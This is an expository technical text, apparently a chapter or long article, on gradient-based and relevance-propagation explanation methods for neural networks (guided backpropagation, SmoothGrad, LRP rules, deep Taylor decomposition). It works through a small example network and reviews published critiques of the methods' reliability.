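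The sharp pictures hardly changed when one asked about a different class, even though they looked like better explanations. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) traced this to the altered rules. They proved that in a simple convolutional network with random weights and enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whichever class it starts from.

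The reason is easiest to see for one small patch of the image and many random filters, which point in all directions. A filter's unit is on if the angle between the filter and the patch is less than 90 degrees. The sum of the filters that are on points in the direction of the patch, and so looks like it, because their components perpendicular to the patch cancel. Guided backpropagation adds up these filters, with weights that are never negative because it blocks negative signals. It therefore reproduces every patch, and so the whole picture.

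The true gradient also uses only the filters that are on, but their positive and negative weights cancel, so in a random network it gives noise. The deconvolution rule uses positive weights but includes the filters that are off, so it gives noise too. With max-pooling, the deconvnet also reconstructs the image, with some texture-like flaws. This is because the largest value in a region nearly always belongs to a unit that is on, so the switches exclude most of the units that are off.

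The effect requires small patches, because a few hundred filters can cover the possible directions of a small patch but not those of a whole image. When Nie and colleagues instead connected every hidden unit to every pixel, 70,000 hidden units gave a worse picture than 64 filters had in the convolutional network.

The proof covers only random weights. For trained networks, Nie and colleagues argue that the filters discard some patches, such as those without edges, and that later layers combine the rest in nearly the same way for every class, so the resulting map is a cleaned-up version of the image. Their measurements on VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, support this. For each of 10,000 images, they made maps for two randomly chosen classes. The two gradient maps differed much more than the two deconvnet maps or the two guided backpropagation maps. They also altered a picture of a panda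 slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a type of fur hat. The gradient map changed markedly, while the other two maps stayed almost the same.

A map that doesn't depend on the class cannot explain why the network chose one class over another, though a map can change with the class and still be a poor explanation. Springenberg and colleagues had judged their method mainly by how sharp the pictures were, and the result shows how unreliable visual quality is as a criterion. Randomisation tests, which scramble a network's weights and check whether the map changes, later showed the same for a wider range of methods.

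### What squared slopes add up to

The plain gradient depends on the network and the class, but its critics in Berlin objected that the scores don't account for the prediction. At (3, 1), the gradient of the example network is (3, −3), so the squared sensitivities are (9, 9). They sum to 18, while the prediction is 6.

The 18 is the squared length of the gradient, by Pythagoras, and one can say exactly what the two nines divide up. Suppose that each input moves by a small amount t times its own slope, which is the direction in which the score climbs fastest. The rise due to input i is its slope times its movement, t(∂f/∂xi)², and the total rise is

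t Σ (∂f/∂xi)² = t‖∇f‖²

With t = 0.01, the input moves from (3, 1) to (3.03, 0.97) and the score rises from 6 to 6.18. Each input accounts for 0.09 of the rise. Squared sensitivity therefore properly decomposes the fastest possible increase in the score, not the score itself. At (6, 2) the score is twice as large, but the squared sensitivities are still (9, 9), and adding 100 to every output wouldn't change them either. Scaling them down to (3, 3) would give the right total at (3, 1), but both inputs would still appear to support the prediction equally, although setting x2 to zero raises the score to 9.

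### Shattered gradients

A slope can also change abruptly between nearby inputs. In the example network, the second hidden unit switches at x1 = 2x2. At (2.01, 1) the score is 3.03 and the gradient is (3, −3). At (1.99, 1) the score is 2.99 and the gradient is (1, 1). The inputs and scores are nearly the same, but the slope for x2 has changed sign. A large network has such a boundary for every hidden unit.

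In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) worked out how this gets worse with depth. They built networks with random weights, a single input and 200 ReLU units per layer, and plotted the slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the slope changed gradually from point to point. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated.

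Balduzzi and colleagues explain this by counting paths. The slope is a sum over the paths through the network whose units are all on. Suppose each input turns on half the units in every layer, and any two inputs both turn on a quarter of them. Then half the paths that are active for one input are also active for the other after one layer, and 1/2^L are after L layers. They prove that the correlation between the gradients at two such inputs is also 1/2^L, or about 0.001 for ten layers. The correlation falls much more slowly in residual networks, which add a layer's input to its output and so give the signal a way around the ReLUs. For one type of residual network with 100 layers, they predict a correlation of 0.7.

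Balduzzi and colleagues were interested in why deep networks are hard to train, not in heatmaps. They proved their theorems for untrained networks and expect shattering to decrease during training. But if some shattering remains, a heatmap of slopes may be accurate for one photograph and useless for another that looks the same.

### Averaging over noisy copies

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found this kind of fluctuation in a trained image classifier. They moved in small steps from one photograph to another that a person could not tell apart from it. The classifier labelled every image on the way correctly, but the slopes for a single pixel varied widely. They suggested that much of the speckle in gradient maps comes from such meaningless local variation, and that averaging would remove it. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image n times and averages the resulting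 maps:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise)

where M is the gradient map and the noise for each pixel has standard deviation σ. They recommend a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies.

At (2.01, 1) in the example network, a little noise puts about half the copies on each side of the boundary, so their average gradient is close to (2, −1). This average is more stable than either gradient, but it doesn't match the slopes of either linear piece of the network. In general, averaging the gradients of the noisy copies gives the gradient of the network's average output over that noise, so SmoothGrad estimates the gradient of a blurred version of the network. The result depends on the amount of blur. At (3, 1), noise with σ = 0.1 leaves it at (3, −3), while σ = 1 gives about (2.3, −1.7). The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) accordingly describes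 the maps as clearer but slightly less precise about the point being explained.

Smilkov and colleagues looked at 200 images and judged the SmoothGrad maps more coherent than the plain gradient maps. They had no correct maps to compare them with, and they say the improvement might have another cause, such as noise affecting different textures differently. They also report that a map's appearance depends on choices made after computing the gradient. A few pixels usually have extreme slopes, and unless one caps them, the rest of the map may be almost black. Taking absolute values gave clearer maps for photographs, perhaps because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one have slopes of opposite sign.

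The noise can also push pixels outside the valid range, for example by making them darker than black. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining speckle to these impossible images and puts the proportion as high as 12.62%. The formula of Smilkov and colleagues does not prevent them, but the textbook's version keeps every copy within the valid range. Researchers have continued to work on both types of remedy, which *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) classifies as adding noise and changing the backward pass. Changing the backward pass had already produced guided backpropagation, so a cleaner map needs evidence that it still describes the network.

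### What change would alter the score?

The gradient is the right quantity to compute for anyone who wants to change a prediction, which is the use Baehrens and colleagues had in mind. Chemists in drug discovery start from a promising compound and try to improve it, so they need to know which substructure to add or remove. With the handwritten digits, the explanation vector of a two marked the strokes the digit needed to become an eight, and adding the vector in equal steps turned many of the twos into eights.

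Even for this purpose, the slope is reliable only for small changes. From (3, 1), the gradient correctly predicts that setting x2 to zero will raise the score by 3. It also predicts that setting x1 to zero will lower the score by 9, from 6 to −3, but the score falls only to 1 because the second unit switches off before x1 reaches zero. A chemist faces the same risk, since one can only add whole substructures to a molecule.

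Nie and colleagues made the altered panda with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel slightly in the direction given by the sign of a gradient. The slopes showed how to change the photograph so that the network would answer "busby", but they did not show what in the original had made it answer "panda".

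## How does layer-wise relevance propagation divide a prediction among its inputs?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the score a network has computed backward through the layers until every input has a share. For the panda, this would give each pixel a number for how much of the "panda" score came from it. Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). By then, other researchers had divided up the scores of simpler classifiers and of one family of layered networks.

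### Classifiers that add up evidence

Some classifiers compute a sum with one term per feature, f(x) = f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + b. Linear models do this, and so do naive Bayes and logistic regression when the score is the log-odds. In *Visual Explanation of Evidence in Additive Classifiers*, Poulin, Eisner and colleagues (2006) used each term fi(xi) as the contribution of its feature. The terms can be nonlinear, so this definition covers more than linear models, but it fails when two features interact. In the example network, the effect of x2 depends on x1, so x2 has no separate term.

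In *Interpreting Individual Classifications of Hierarchical Networks*, Landecker, Thomure and colleagues (2013) extended the definition to networks with several layers. They preferred contributions over gradients because a linear model has the same gradient for every input, as the investment example showed.

Their method, contribution propagation, works backward from the classifier at the top:

contribution of i = Σ (share of i in j) × (contribution of j)

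The sum runs over the units j that receive i as an input. Landecker and colleagues required the shares in each unit to lie between 0 and 1 and to add up to 1. They worked out the shares for a type of network, modelled on the visual cortex, that alternates layers of pattern-matching units with layers of maximum units. A pattern-matching unit compares its inputs with a stored pattern, and the inputs closest to the pattern get the largest shares. A maximum unit outputs its largest input, and that input gets the whole share. A linear classifier makes the decision from the top layer, and the classifier's terms supply the first contributions.

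They trained such a network to tell chairs from dalmatians, and it classified 94% of the test images correctly. Judging the heatmaps by eye, they found that it had classified 5 of 60 test images correctly mainly because of the background. The count is small and subjective, but accuracy alone would not reveal this kind of fault.

Since no share can be negative, an input can never contribute negatively to a unit inside the network. Negative contributions come only from the linear classifier at the top. Excluding negative shares is reasonable for a unit that takes a maximum, but an ordinary neuron has negative weights. Landecker and colleagues left networks with convolutions to future work.

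### Passing relevance down a layer

Bach and colleagues first defined LRP by constraints rather than a formula. The main constraint is that the relevance scores in every layer add up to f(x). Each neuron passes its relevance to its inputs in portions called messages. A neuron's relevance is the sum of the messages it receives from above, and the messages it sends down must add up to the same amount.

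Many divisions satisfy these constraints, and some make no sense. Bach and colleagues give the example of dividing a linear model's score in proportion to the absolute size of each term. For f = 2x1 + 2x2 at (3, −1), the terms are 6 and −2, so x1 gets 3 and x2 gets 1. These scores add up to the correct total of 4, but x2's score is positive even though x2 lowers the output.

Their basic rule keeps the signs. Neuron i, with activation xi, adds zij = xi wij to the sum in neuron j above it, and the whole sum is zj = Σ zij + bj, where bj is the bias. The message from j to i is

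Ri←j = (zij / zj) Rj

so each input receives relevance in proportion to what it added to the sum.

In the example network at (3, 1), the output is 6. The first hidden unit contributes 4 and the second contributes 2 × 1 = 2, so their relevances are 4 and 2. The first unit's sum is 3 + 1 = 4, so it passes 3 to x1 and 1 to x2. The second unit's sum is 3 − 2 = 1, so x1 receives 3/1 of the unit's relevance of 2, which is 6, and x2 receives −2/1 of it, which is −4. The totals are 9 for x1 and −3 for x2, which add up to 6.

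The formula contains no derivatives, so it also works for neurons whose activation function isn't differentiable. The activation function matters only through the neuron's output, which determines how much relevance the neuron gets from the layer above. Bach and colleagues trained networks with two different activation functions on handwritten digits and got similar heatmaps from both.

Under the basic rule, as with contributions in a linear model, an input of zero gets a score of zero, so blank pixels coded as 0 get no relevance. For some of the digit networks, Bach and his co-authors coded ink as 1 and blank paper as −1 so that blank pixels could also count as evidence. In the heatmap for a handwritten four, the gap at the top then had strong positive scores, since closing it would make the digit a nine. When they explained the score for "nine" instead, the gap counted against it.

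### Keeping the shares bounded

When positive and negative terms nearly cancel, zj is close to zero and the fractions zij / zj become very large. At (2.01, 1), the second hidden unit's sum is only 0.01 and its relevance is 0.02, which the basic rule splits into messages of 4.02 and −4. The input scores are then (6.03, −3), but at (1.99, 1), where the unit is off, they are (1.99, 1).

The epsilon rule prevents this by adding a small positive constant ε to the denominator, or subtracting it if zj is negative, so that the denominator always moves away from zero:

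Ri←j = zij / (zj ± ε) × Rj

With ε = 1 between the hidden units and the inputs, the scores are about (1.55, 0.71) at (2.01, 1) and about (1.49, 0.75) at (1.99, 1), so they no longer jump. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Samek, Arras and colleagues) states that propagation methods don't suffer from shattered gradients. In this example that is true of the epsilon rule, but not of the basic rule. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023) points out that in a network whose only nonlinearity is ReLU, the basic rule gives the same scores as multiplying the gradient by the input. Its scores therefore jump wherever the gradient does.

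Adding ε makes the division more stable but loses some of the relevance. At (3, 1), the first hidden unit divides by 5 instead of 4 and passes down 2.4 and 0.8. The second divides by 2 instead of 1 and passes down 3 and −2. The input scores are (5.4, −1.2), which add up to 4.2, so ε has absorbed 1.8 of the original 6. The second unit loses half its relevance and the first only a fifth, because ε has a larger effect when the sum is small.

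Bach and colleagues saw this in a network trained on ImageNet photographs. With ε = 0.01 the heatmaps had the finest detail and the most negative scores, and with ε = 100 they were coarser and more positive. They suggest that neurons with small sums produce a large part of the negative messages, and that a large ε suppresses those neurons' messages first. They checked this on only a few images and called the argument qualitative.

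### Evidence for and against

The alpha-beta rule avoids small denominators by dividing up the positive and negative terms separately. In the form that Samek and colleagues gave in 2016, it is

Ri←j = (α zij⁺ / Σ zij⁺ − β zij⁻ / Σ zij⁻) Rj

where zij⁺ is the positive part of a term, zij⁻ is the negative part, and α − β = 1. The positive terms share α times the neuron's relevance, the negative terms share −β times it, and the total is conserved. Readers of the 2015 paper will find the condition α + β = 1 instead, because there the second fraction has a plus sign and β is negative. A common choice is α = 2 and β = 1, which fixes the negative messages at half the size of the positive ones.

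With α = 1 and β = 0, only the positive terms count. If the activations are never negative, as after a ReLU, this becomes the z-plus rule:

Ri←j = xi wij⁺ / Σ xi wij⁺ × Rj

where wij⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. The shares now lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, just as Landecker and colleagues had required. The basic rule breaks the first of those conditions, since the shares in the second hidden unit are 3 and −2.

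At (3, 1), the first hidden unit still passes 3 to x1 and 1 to x2 under the z-plus rule, because both of its terms are positive. The second passes its whole relevance of 2 to x1, so the scores are (5, 1). With α = 2 and β = 1, the second unit passes 4 to x1 and −2 to x2. The second fraction would be 0/0 for the first unit and the output, which have no negative terms, so here they divide their relevance among the positive terms.

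| Rule | From the first hidden unit | From the second hidden unit | Scores for x1 and x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 and 1 | 6 and −4 | 9 and −3 | 6 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 2.4 and 0.8 | 3 and −2 | 5.4 and −1.2 | 4.2 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 3 and 1 | 4 and −2 | 7 and −1 | 6 |
| z-plus | 3 and 1 | 2 and 0 | 5 and 1 | 6 |

The sign of x2's relevance depends on the rule because x2 raises the first hidden unit and lowers the second. Under every rule, x2 receives a positive message from the first unit, but the rules differ in how much they subtract for the second. The basic rule subtracts 4, because x2 contributes −2 to the second unit's sum, twice the size of the sum itself. The z-plus rule subtracts nothing. Between these two rules, the sign depends on the choice of α and β, and x2's relevance is exactly zero when α = 1.5 and β = 0.5.

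A positive z-plus score therefore means only that an input helped to activate units that supported the output, so the output need not fall when that input is removed. Setting x2 to zero raises the output from 6 to 9, matching the basic rule's score of −3. But setting x1 to zero lowers the output by 5, matching the z-plus rule's 5 rather than the basic rule's 9. No rule whose scores add up to the output could match both effects, because 5 and −3 add up to 2, not 6.

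### What happens at a bias

The example network has no biases, and this makes conservation look easier than it is. A bias is part of the sum zj but belongs to no input. Under the basic rule, the messages from neuron j add up to

Rj (1 − bj / zj)

so a positive bias in an active neuron absorbs relevance. For the network 2 × max(0, 3x + 1) at x = 1, the output is 8. The input supplies 3 of the 4 units in the sum and gets a score of 6, and the remaining 2 stays with the bias. A negative bias has the opposite effect. For 2 × max(0, 3x − 1) at x = 1, the output is 4, but the input again gets a score of 6.

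Bach and colleagues allow the missing relevance to be spread over the inputs if necessary. The 2016 form of the alpha-beta rule does this implicitly, because it leaves the bias out of the denominators. In the network with the positive bias, it would give the input all 8 points. The total is then exact, but 2 of those points come from the bias, since the network outputs 2 even when x is zero. It seems better to leave these points with the bias and report how many there are. Relevance that ε absorbs differs from relevance left with the bias, because ε is not part of the network and whoever makes the heatmap chooses its size.

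### Kernels and visual words

In 2015 many image classifiers were still not neural networks, and Bach and colleagues devoted much of their paper to another kind, the bag-of-words classifier. It describes small regions of an image by lists of numbers called local features, and compares each feature with a vocabulary of typical features, the "visual words". It then represents the image as a histogram of how strongly each word is present. A support vector machine scores the histogram by comparing it with those of training images, using a similarity measure called a kernel.

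These steps also form layers, so one can divide the score in reverse order, starting with the visual words. This first division is exact if the kernel is a sum with one term per word. Each word then gets its own terms plus an equal share of the bias. The histogram intersection kernel has this form, since it takes the smaller of the two images' values for each word and adds them up. For other differentiable kernels, Bach and his co-authors approximate the division with a Taylor expansion around a nearby histogram that scores zero.

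Each word's relevance is then divided among the local features in proportion to how much they added to that word. A word that is absent from the image can also affect the score. Since no local feature produced it, its relevance is split equally among all of them. Each local feature then divides its relevance equally among the pixels of its region. In one experiment the largest regions were 36 pixels wide, so the heatmap could not show much finer detail.

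The heatmaps still revealed some patterns in how the classifiers scored images. For aeroplanes, blue sky seemed to count in favour of the class, and the tail consistently counted against it. A classifier for cats gave positive scores to wood and plaster that resembled fur. LRP also suits text classifiers. *What is relevant in a text document?* uses it to score the words of a document for both a support vector machine and a neural network.

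### The same rule as a random walk

In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) arrived at the z-plus rule from a model of human visual attention. They imagine a random walk that starts at the output unit for a class and steps down one layer at a time. From each neuron, the walk moves to one of the inputs with positive weights, with probability proportional to the input's activation times its weight. The attention map shows the probability that the walk passes through each neuron.

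In the example network with input (3, 1), the walk goes to the first hidden unit with probability 4/6 and to the second with probability 2/6. From the first unit it continues to x1 with probability 3/4, and from the second it always goes to x1, so it ends at x1 with probability 5/6 and at x2 with probability 1/6. Multiplying these probabilities by the score of 6 gives (5, 1), the same result as the z-plus rule. Samek and colleagues identified excitation backprop as the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0.

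The probabilities make sense only if no activation is negative. Subtracting the average image can make pixel values negative, so Zhang and colleagues stop the walk before it reaches the pixels. Stopping early mattered little to them because they mainly wanted to locate objects.

They found that ignoring negative weights had a drawback. In a picture with an elephant and a zebra, the map for "elephant" failed to suppress the zebra. To correct this, they constructed a "non-elephant" unit by reversing the signs of the elephant unit's weights, and subtracted its map from the original. The subtraction cancels neurons that support both units, which makes the map more specific to elephants. It also restores some of the negative evidence that the z-plus rule leaves out.

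### Different rules at different depths

Bach and colleagues left the choice of rule to the user, and researchers later began combining several rules in one backward pass. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of networks that classify tissue images, uses the epsilon rule with ε = 1 in the final, fully connected layer and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers below.

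Samek and colleagues explain that rules are mixed in this way because no single rule suits all models and data. Layers differ in their nonlinear functions and in the values they take as input. For example, pixels can be negative, while the activations in a ReLU network cannot. Samek, Arras and colleagues accept having to design the backward pass for each layer because the resulting method is fast and less noisy than the gradient.

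Mixing rules also adds settings that are independent of the network. The epsilon calculation above was itself a mixture, since it used ε = 1 at only one step. Using ε = 1 at the output too would have shrunk both scores by a seventh. That would hardly change how someone reads the heatmap, but the choice between the alpha-beta and z-plus rules changed the sign of x2's score. An LRP heatmap is therefore hard to interpret without a list of its rules. Bach and his co-authors described their rules as heuristic and asked whether messages in proportion to the weighted activations could be justified analytically; a derivation from Taylor expansions followed.

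### Was LRP the first?

BIFOLD's *Horses, airplanes, and the question of what explainable AI actually explains* describes LRP as "the first general method for systematically explaining neural network decisions". Klaus-Robert Müller, one of the inventors of LRP, co-directs the institute.

Neither description is literally correct. Baehrens and colleagues, including Müller, had published a method for explaining single decisions of any classifier in 2010, and Simonyan and colleagues had computed gradient maps for a large image network in 2013. Although a gradient could be said to explain only how the score responds to change, not the score itself, Landecker and colleagues also cite 2010 work by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who used game theory to explain individual classifications. Their method treats the classifier as a black box, so it also applies to neural networks, though it has to sample from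 an exponentially large set of possible inputs.

Contribution propagation, published in 2013, already passed contributions recursively from the classifier down to the pixels and required each unit's shares to add up to 1, so LRP was not the first method to pass contributions backward through a network and conserve them. Landecker and colleagues also wrote that contribution propagation applied to feed-forward hierarchical networks in general. For the bag-of-words classifiers, Bach and colleagues credit Uijlings and colleagues (2012) with an exact division for one kernel. They call the linear case "not a novelty", but their 60 references include neither Poulin nor Landecker. A year later, Samek and colleagues, who had all co-authored the 2015 paper, cited both Poulin and Landecker as decomposition approaches.

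Bach and his co-authors still added something substantial. Landecker and colleagues had formulas for pattern matching, maxima and a linear classifier, and had tested them on one kind of four-layer network. The 2015 LRP rules apply to any neuron that computes a weighted sum, and they allow an input to count against a neuron. They also worked on an ImageNet network that other people had built, without retraining it. LRP was arguably the first backward decomposition with explicit rules for standard deep networks.

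## What justifies the propagation rules, and has the justification held?

Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, derived several LRP rules from Taylor expansions, whereas the original LRP paper had offered only heuristics. Montavon, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2017) published the journal version under the same title. The derivation is exact for a network with one hidden layer, but in deeper networks it relies on an approximation that can fail. At any depth, it also leaves open a choice that determines how each neuron's relevance is divided.

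### Expanding the whole network at once

The simplest version ignores the layers and treats the network as a single function. It needs a root point x̃, which is an input with a score of zero. The Taylor expansion around that point is

f(x) = f(x̃) + Σ (∂f/∂xi at x̃)(xi − x̃i) + ε

where ε stands for the higher-order terms. Since f(x̃) is zero, the terms of the sum can serve as relevance scores, and they add up to f(x) if ε is zero too. Montavon and colleagues illustrate a good root with a photograph of a building: it would be the same photograph with the building blurred and the trees and sky unchanged. The difference x − x̃ then contains only the building, so no other pixels can receive relevance.

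In the example network, the nearest root to (3, 1) is (0, 0). Both hidden units are active everywhere between the two points, and the slopes there are (3, −3). The scores are therefore 3 × 3 = 9 and −3 × 1 = −3. The basic LRP rule gives the same result.

In a large network, finding the nearest root is an optimisation problem that may have no practical solution. The root may also look the same as the input, as the altered panda does, so that the difference between them shows nothing a person could recognise. The slopes at the root may be shattered too. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, describe a more general problem. The first-order expansion is reliable only if the root lies in the same linear piece of the network, or "linear region", as the input. The number of these regions in a ReLU network can grow exponentially with depth, and they may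 be tiny.

Montavon and colleagues tried the method on pairs of handwritten digits. They trained networks to output 100 if one of the two digits was between 0 and 3, and 0 otherwise. They used the nearest image that scored less than a tenth of the original's score as the root. With one hidden layer, the heatmaps marked the right digit but missed parts of it, and a large fraction of the relevance disappeared. With a second hidden layer, the heatmaps were noisy as well as incomplete. Searching for roots took too much computation for two large ImageNet networks.

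### One expansion per neuron

Deep Taylor decomposition replaces this one difficult expansion with many easy ones. Like LRP, it works down from the output score. At each neuron j, it assumes that the relevance is the neuron's activation hj times a positive factor cj that stays constant near the current input:

Rj = cj hj = cj max(0, Σ xi wij + bj)

In the example network the output is h1 + 2h2, so the factors are exactly 1 and 2. The next step is to choose a root point for the neuron, meaning values x̃i of its inputs at which the weighted sum is zero. An active ReLU is linear down to that point, so there are no higher-order terms, and the message to input i is

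Ri←j = cj wij (xi − x̃i)

The messages then add up layer by layer, as in LRP.

One finds a root by starting at the actual input and moving along a line, in a direction v, until the weighted sum reaches zero. Inserting that root into the formula gives

Ri←j = vi wij / (Σ vi wij) × Rj

The rules don't require computing cj separately, because it is already part of Rj. Each propagation rule corresponds to a direction in which the inputs are moved. Moving all the inputs towards zero (vi = xi) gives the basic rule. Moving only the inputs with positive weights towards zero gives the z-plus rule.

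At (3, 1), both of h1's weights are positive, so the z-plus search lowers both inputs and reaches the root (0, 0). The terms are 1 × (3 − 0) = 3 and 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. For h2, only x1 has a positive weight, so the search lowers x1 and keeps x2 at 1. It reaches the root of x1 − 2x2 at (2, 1), where the terms are 1 × (3 − 2) = 1 and −2 × (1 − 1) = 0. Multiplying these by the factor of 2 gives 2 and 0, and adding the terms from h1 gives a total of (5, 1).

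Montavon and colleagues choose the direction according to the values a layer can receive. After a ReLU, no value is negative, and the z-plus search respects this because it never goes below zero. Pixels have a lowest value li and a highest value hi, so for the first layer the search moves pixels with positive weights towards li and pixels with negative weights towards hi. This gives the pixel rule

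Ri←j = (xi wij − li wij⁺ − hi wij⁻) / Σ (xi wij − li wij⁺ − hi wij⁻) × Rj

where wij⁻ is the negative part of the weight. A dark pixel can now count as evidence, if a bright one in its place would have held the neuron down. For inputs without limits, the direction v = w leads to the nearest root and divides the relevance in proportion to the squared weights.

| Rule | Root for h1 | Root for h2 | Scores for x1 and x2 |
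|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 9 and −3 |
| z-plus | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | 5 and 1 |
| Pixel rule, values from 0 to 4 | (0, 0) | (2.67, 1.33) | 3.67 and 2.33 |
| Squared weights | (1, −1) | (2.8, 1.4) | 2.4 and 3.6 |

All four pairs of scores add up to 6. The basic rule's root is also a possible input to a hidden layer, so the range of values alone is no reason to prefer z-plus. Montavon and colleagues prefer z-plus because they also require that no score be negative. They note that this assumes the model contains no contradictory evidence. The example network doesn't meet that assumption, because x2 lowers h2.

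The derivation also requires biases that are zero or negative. The network 2 × max(0, 3x − 1) has its root at x = 1/3, so at x = 1 the input receives a relevance of 6 × (1 − 1/3) = 4, which is the whole output. The basic rule gave the input 6. But 2 × max(0, 3x + 1) has its root at x = −1/3, which is not a valid input if x cannot be negative. The ImageNet networks did have positive biases, and Montavon and colleagues treated each one as an extra neuron that could absorb relevance.

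### When the factor changes

With several hidden layers, the factor cj is no longer exactly constant. Montavon and colleagues argue that it depends only weakly on the activations below, and approximate it as a constant. They also trained a small model to predict each neuron's relevance instead, and got heatmaps of similar quality.

The approximation can fail in the example network. Suppose that x1 is itself the output of a ReLU neuron in an earlier layer, and that x2 stays at 1. When x1 is 3, the z-plus rule gives it a relevance of 5, so the factor is 5/3. If x1 falls to 2, h2 switches off, the relevance of x1 is 2, and the factor is 1. But the next expansion uses a root where x1 is zero, well below the value at which h2 switches off, and treats the factor as 5/3 over the whole range from 3 to 0.

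Sixt and Landgraf make the general objection that no factor can be constant for every input. A factor might be constant locally if the root stays in the input's linear region, but the rules don't guarantee this. They also prove that expanding layer by layer doesn't make the regions larger. A layer's root must still lie in the region set by all the layers above it.

They tested this on a network with three ReLU layers of ten units, random weights and no positive biases, by comparing the slopes at 1,000 random inputs with the slopes at the corresponding roots. All four rules, including z-plus and the squared-weights rule, produced some roots where the slopes differed, so those roots lay in the wrong region. At some roots the network's output was the same as at the original input, so the move to the root explained none of the score. One untrained network is enough to refute a general guarantee,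 but this test doesn't show how often the problem occurs in trained networks.

### How free is the choice of root?

The choice of root is a problem even with one hidden layer, where the factors are exact. Every point with x1 = 2x2 is a root of h2. The z-plus rule uses (2, 1), but (3, 1.5) is also a possible input and is closer to the actual input, (3, 1). Using that root would assign all of h2's relevance to x2, because only x2 changes, and the total scores would be (3, 3). These scores are conserved and non-negative, as are the z-plus scores of (5, 1), and the Taylor expansion gives no reason to prefer either.

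For deeper networks, Sixt and Landgraf distinguish two cases. If the root stays fixed while the input moves within its linear region, deep Taylor decomposition reduces to the gradient times the difference between input and root, so it has the gradient's jumps, the problem it was supposed to avoid. If the root moves with the input, as it does under z-plus, the relevance passed down also depends on how the root moves, because the next expansion differentiates that relevance. The theory puts almost no limits on that movement, so they conclude that a suitable choice of roots could justify any explanation.

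This undermines the justification more than the rules. A heatmap made with z-plus may still be useful, but its derivation from a Taylor expansion is no reason to trust it over one derived with different roots. People did cite the theory as a reason to trust LRP. Sixt and Landgraf quote a 2022 overview, co-written by Samek, that lists "theoretical underpinning" among LRP's main advantages.

### Why positive shares lose the upper layers

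The ban on negative scores causes a separate problem. In the backward pass for a given input, the z-plus rule multiplies each layer's relevance scores by a matrix of nonnegative shares. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) proved in *When Explanations Lie* that a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The upper layers can then make the heatmap stronger or weaker but cannot change its pattern.

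In the example network at (3, 1), h1 passes 75% of its relevance to x1, and h2 passes 100%. No matter how the output divides its score between them, x1 must get between 75% and 100% of it. If we add a layer above with two units, one dividing its relevance 60:40 between h1 and h2 and the other 40:60, x1 receives 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 100% = 85% of the first unit's relevance and 90% of the second's. The possible range shrinks from 25 percentage points to 5, and further layers would shrink it again. Under the basic rule, h2 passes on shares of 3 and −2, so no such bound applies.

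The theorem concerns an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices that converges to a limit. It excludes limits in which a column is zero or two columns are orthogonal. Orthogonal columns here would mean two neurons with no inputs in common. Fully connected layers meet these conditions. Convolutions with 1 × 1 filters never mix different positions in the image, so the pattern converges only within each position. Larger, overlapping filters converge more slowly than full connections. The speed of convergence matters because real networks have a finite number of layers. In a simulation with matrices shaped like those of VGG-16, positive matrices converged to the limit of computer precision after seven multiplications.

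The result covers z-plus and its equivalents, the squared-weights rule and the pixel rule. It doesn't cover the basic rule or DeepLIFT, a method that propagates differences from a reference input and lets positive and negative relevance mix. It also doesn't cover the alpha-beta rule with β above zero, which has negative shares, so Sixt and colleagues tested that rule experimentally. They sent two random relevance vectors down from an upper layer and compared their directions lower down. With the common setting α = 2 and β = 1, the vectors still became almost parallel in VGG-16 and in ResNet-50, a residual network. With α = 5 and β = 4, they converged less in VGG-16, but the heatmaps were noisier.

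In the 2015 experiments, deep Taylor heatmaps for the two ImageNet networks looked much alike, which Montavon and colleagues took as a sign that the method works well with different architectures. The findings above suggest that the heatmaps may also have looked alike because they depended little on the upper layers of either network.

### Repairs and replies

The developers of LRP had noticed part of the problem. In their 2017 overview, Montavon, Samek and Müller recommended using few fully connected layers, because relevance could otherwise lose its connection to the class. Kohlbrenner and others, including Samek, proposed using the basic rule in the fully connected layers and z-plus or alpha-beta in the convolutional layers. Sixt and colleagues found that this mixture made the heatmaps for VGG-16 respond to the upper layers, but mainly by strengthening or weakening coarse patches of a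 fixed pattern. The mixture didn't solve the problem for ResNet-50. That network averages over all positions before its final layer, and its last convolutions work on only a 7 × 7 grid, so they combine information from nearly the whole image.

Arras, Osman and Samek replied more directly in 2022. They tested explanations of a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects, and found that z-plus heatmaps marked the relevant objects particularly well. They suggested that the convergence might dominate only in networks with very many layers. That is hard to reconcile with what Sixt and colleagues measured in a six-layer network, where the z-plus vectors had a median cosine similarity above 0.999999 (1 means the same direction).

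Sixt and Landgraf then trained a similar network and compared 1,000 heatmaps for the correct answer with heatmaps for a wrong answer and for a different question. The heatmaps changed with the question but not visibly with the answer. The network combines the question with the image features before its final layers, so the question affects the activations that z-plus uses to divide relevance. The answer only determines where propagation starts at the output, and its influence fades as relevance is passed back toward the image. The two groups' observations can therefore both be right. The heatmap finds the object the question is about, but it doesn't explain why the network answered "cube" and not "sphere".

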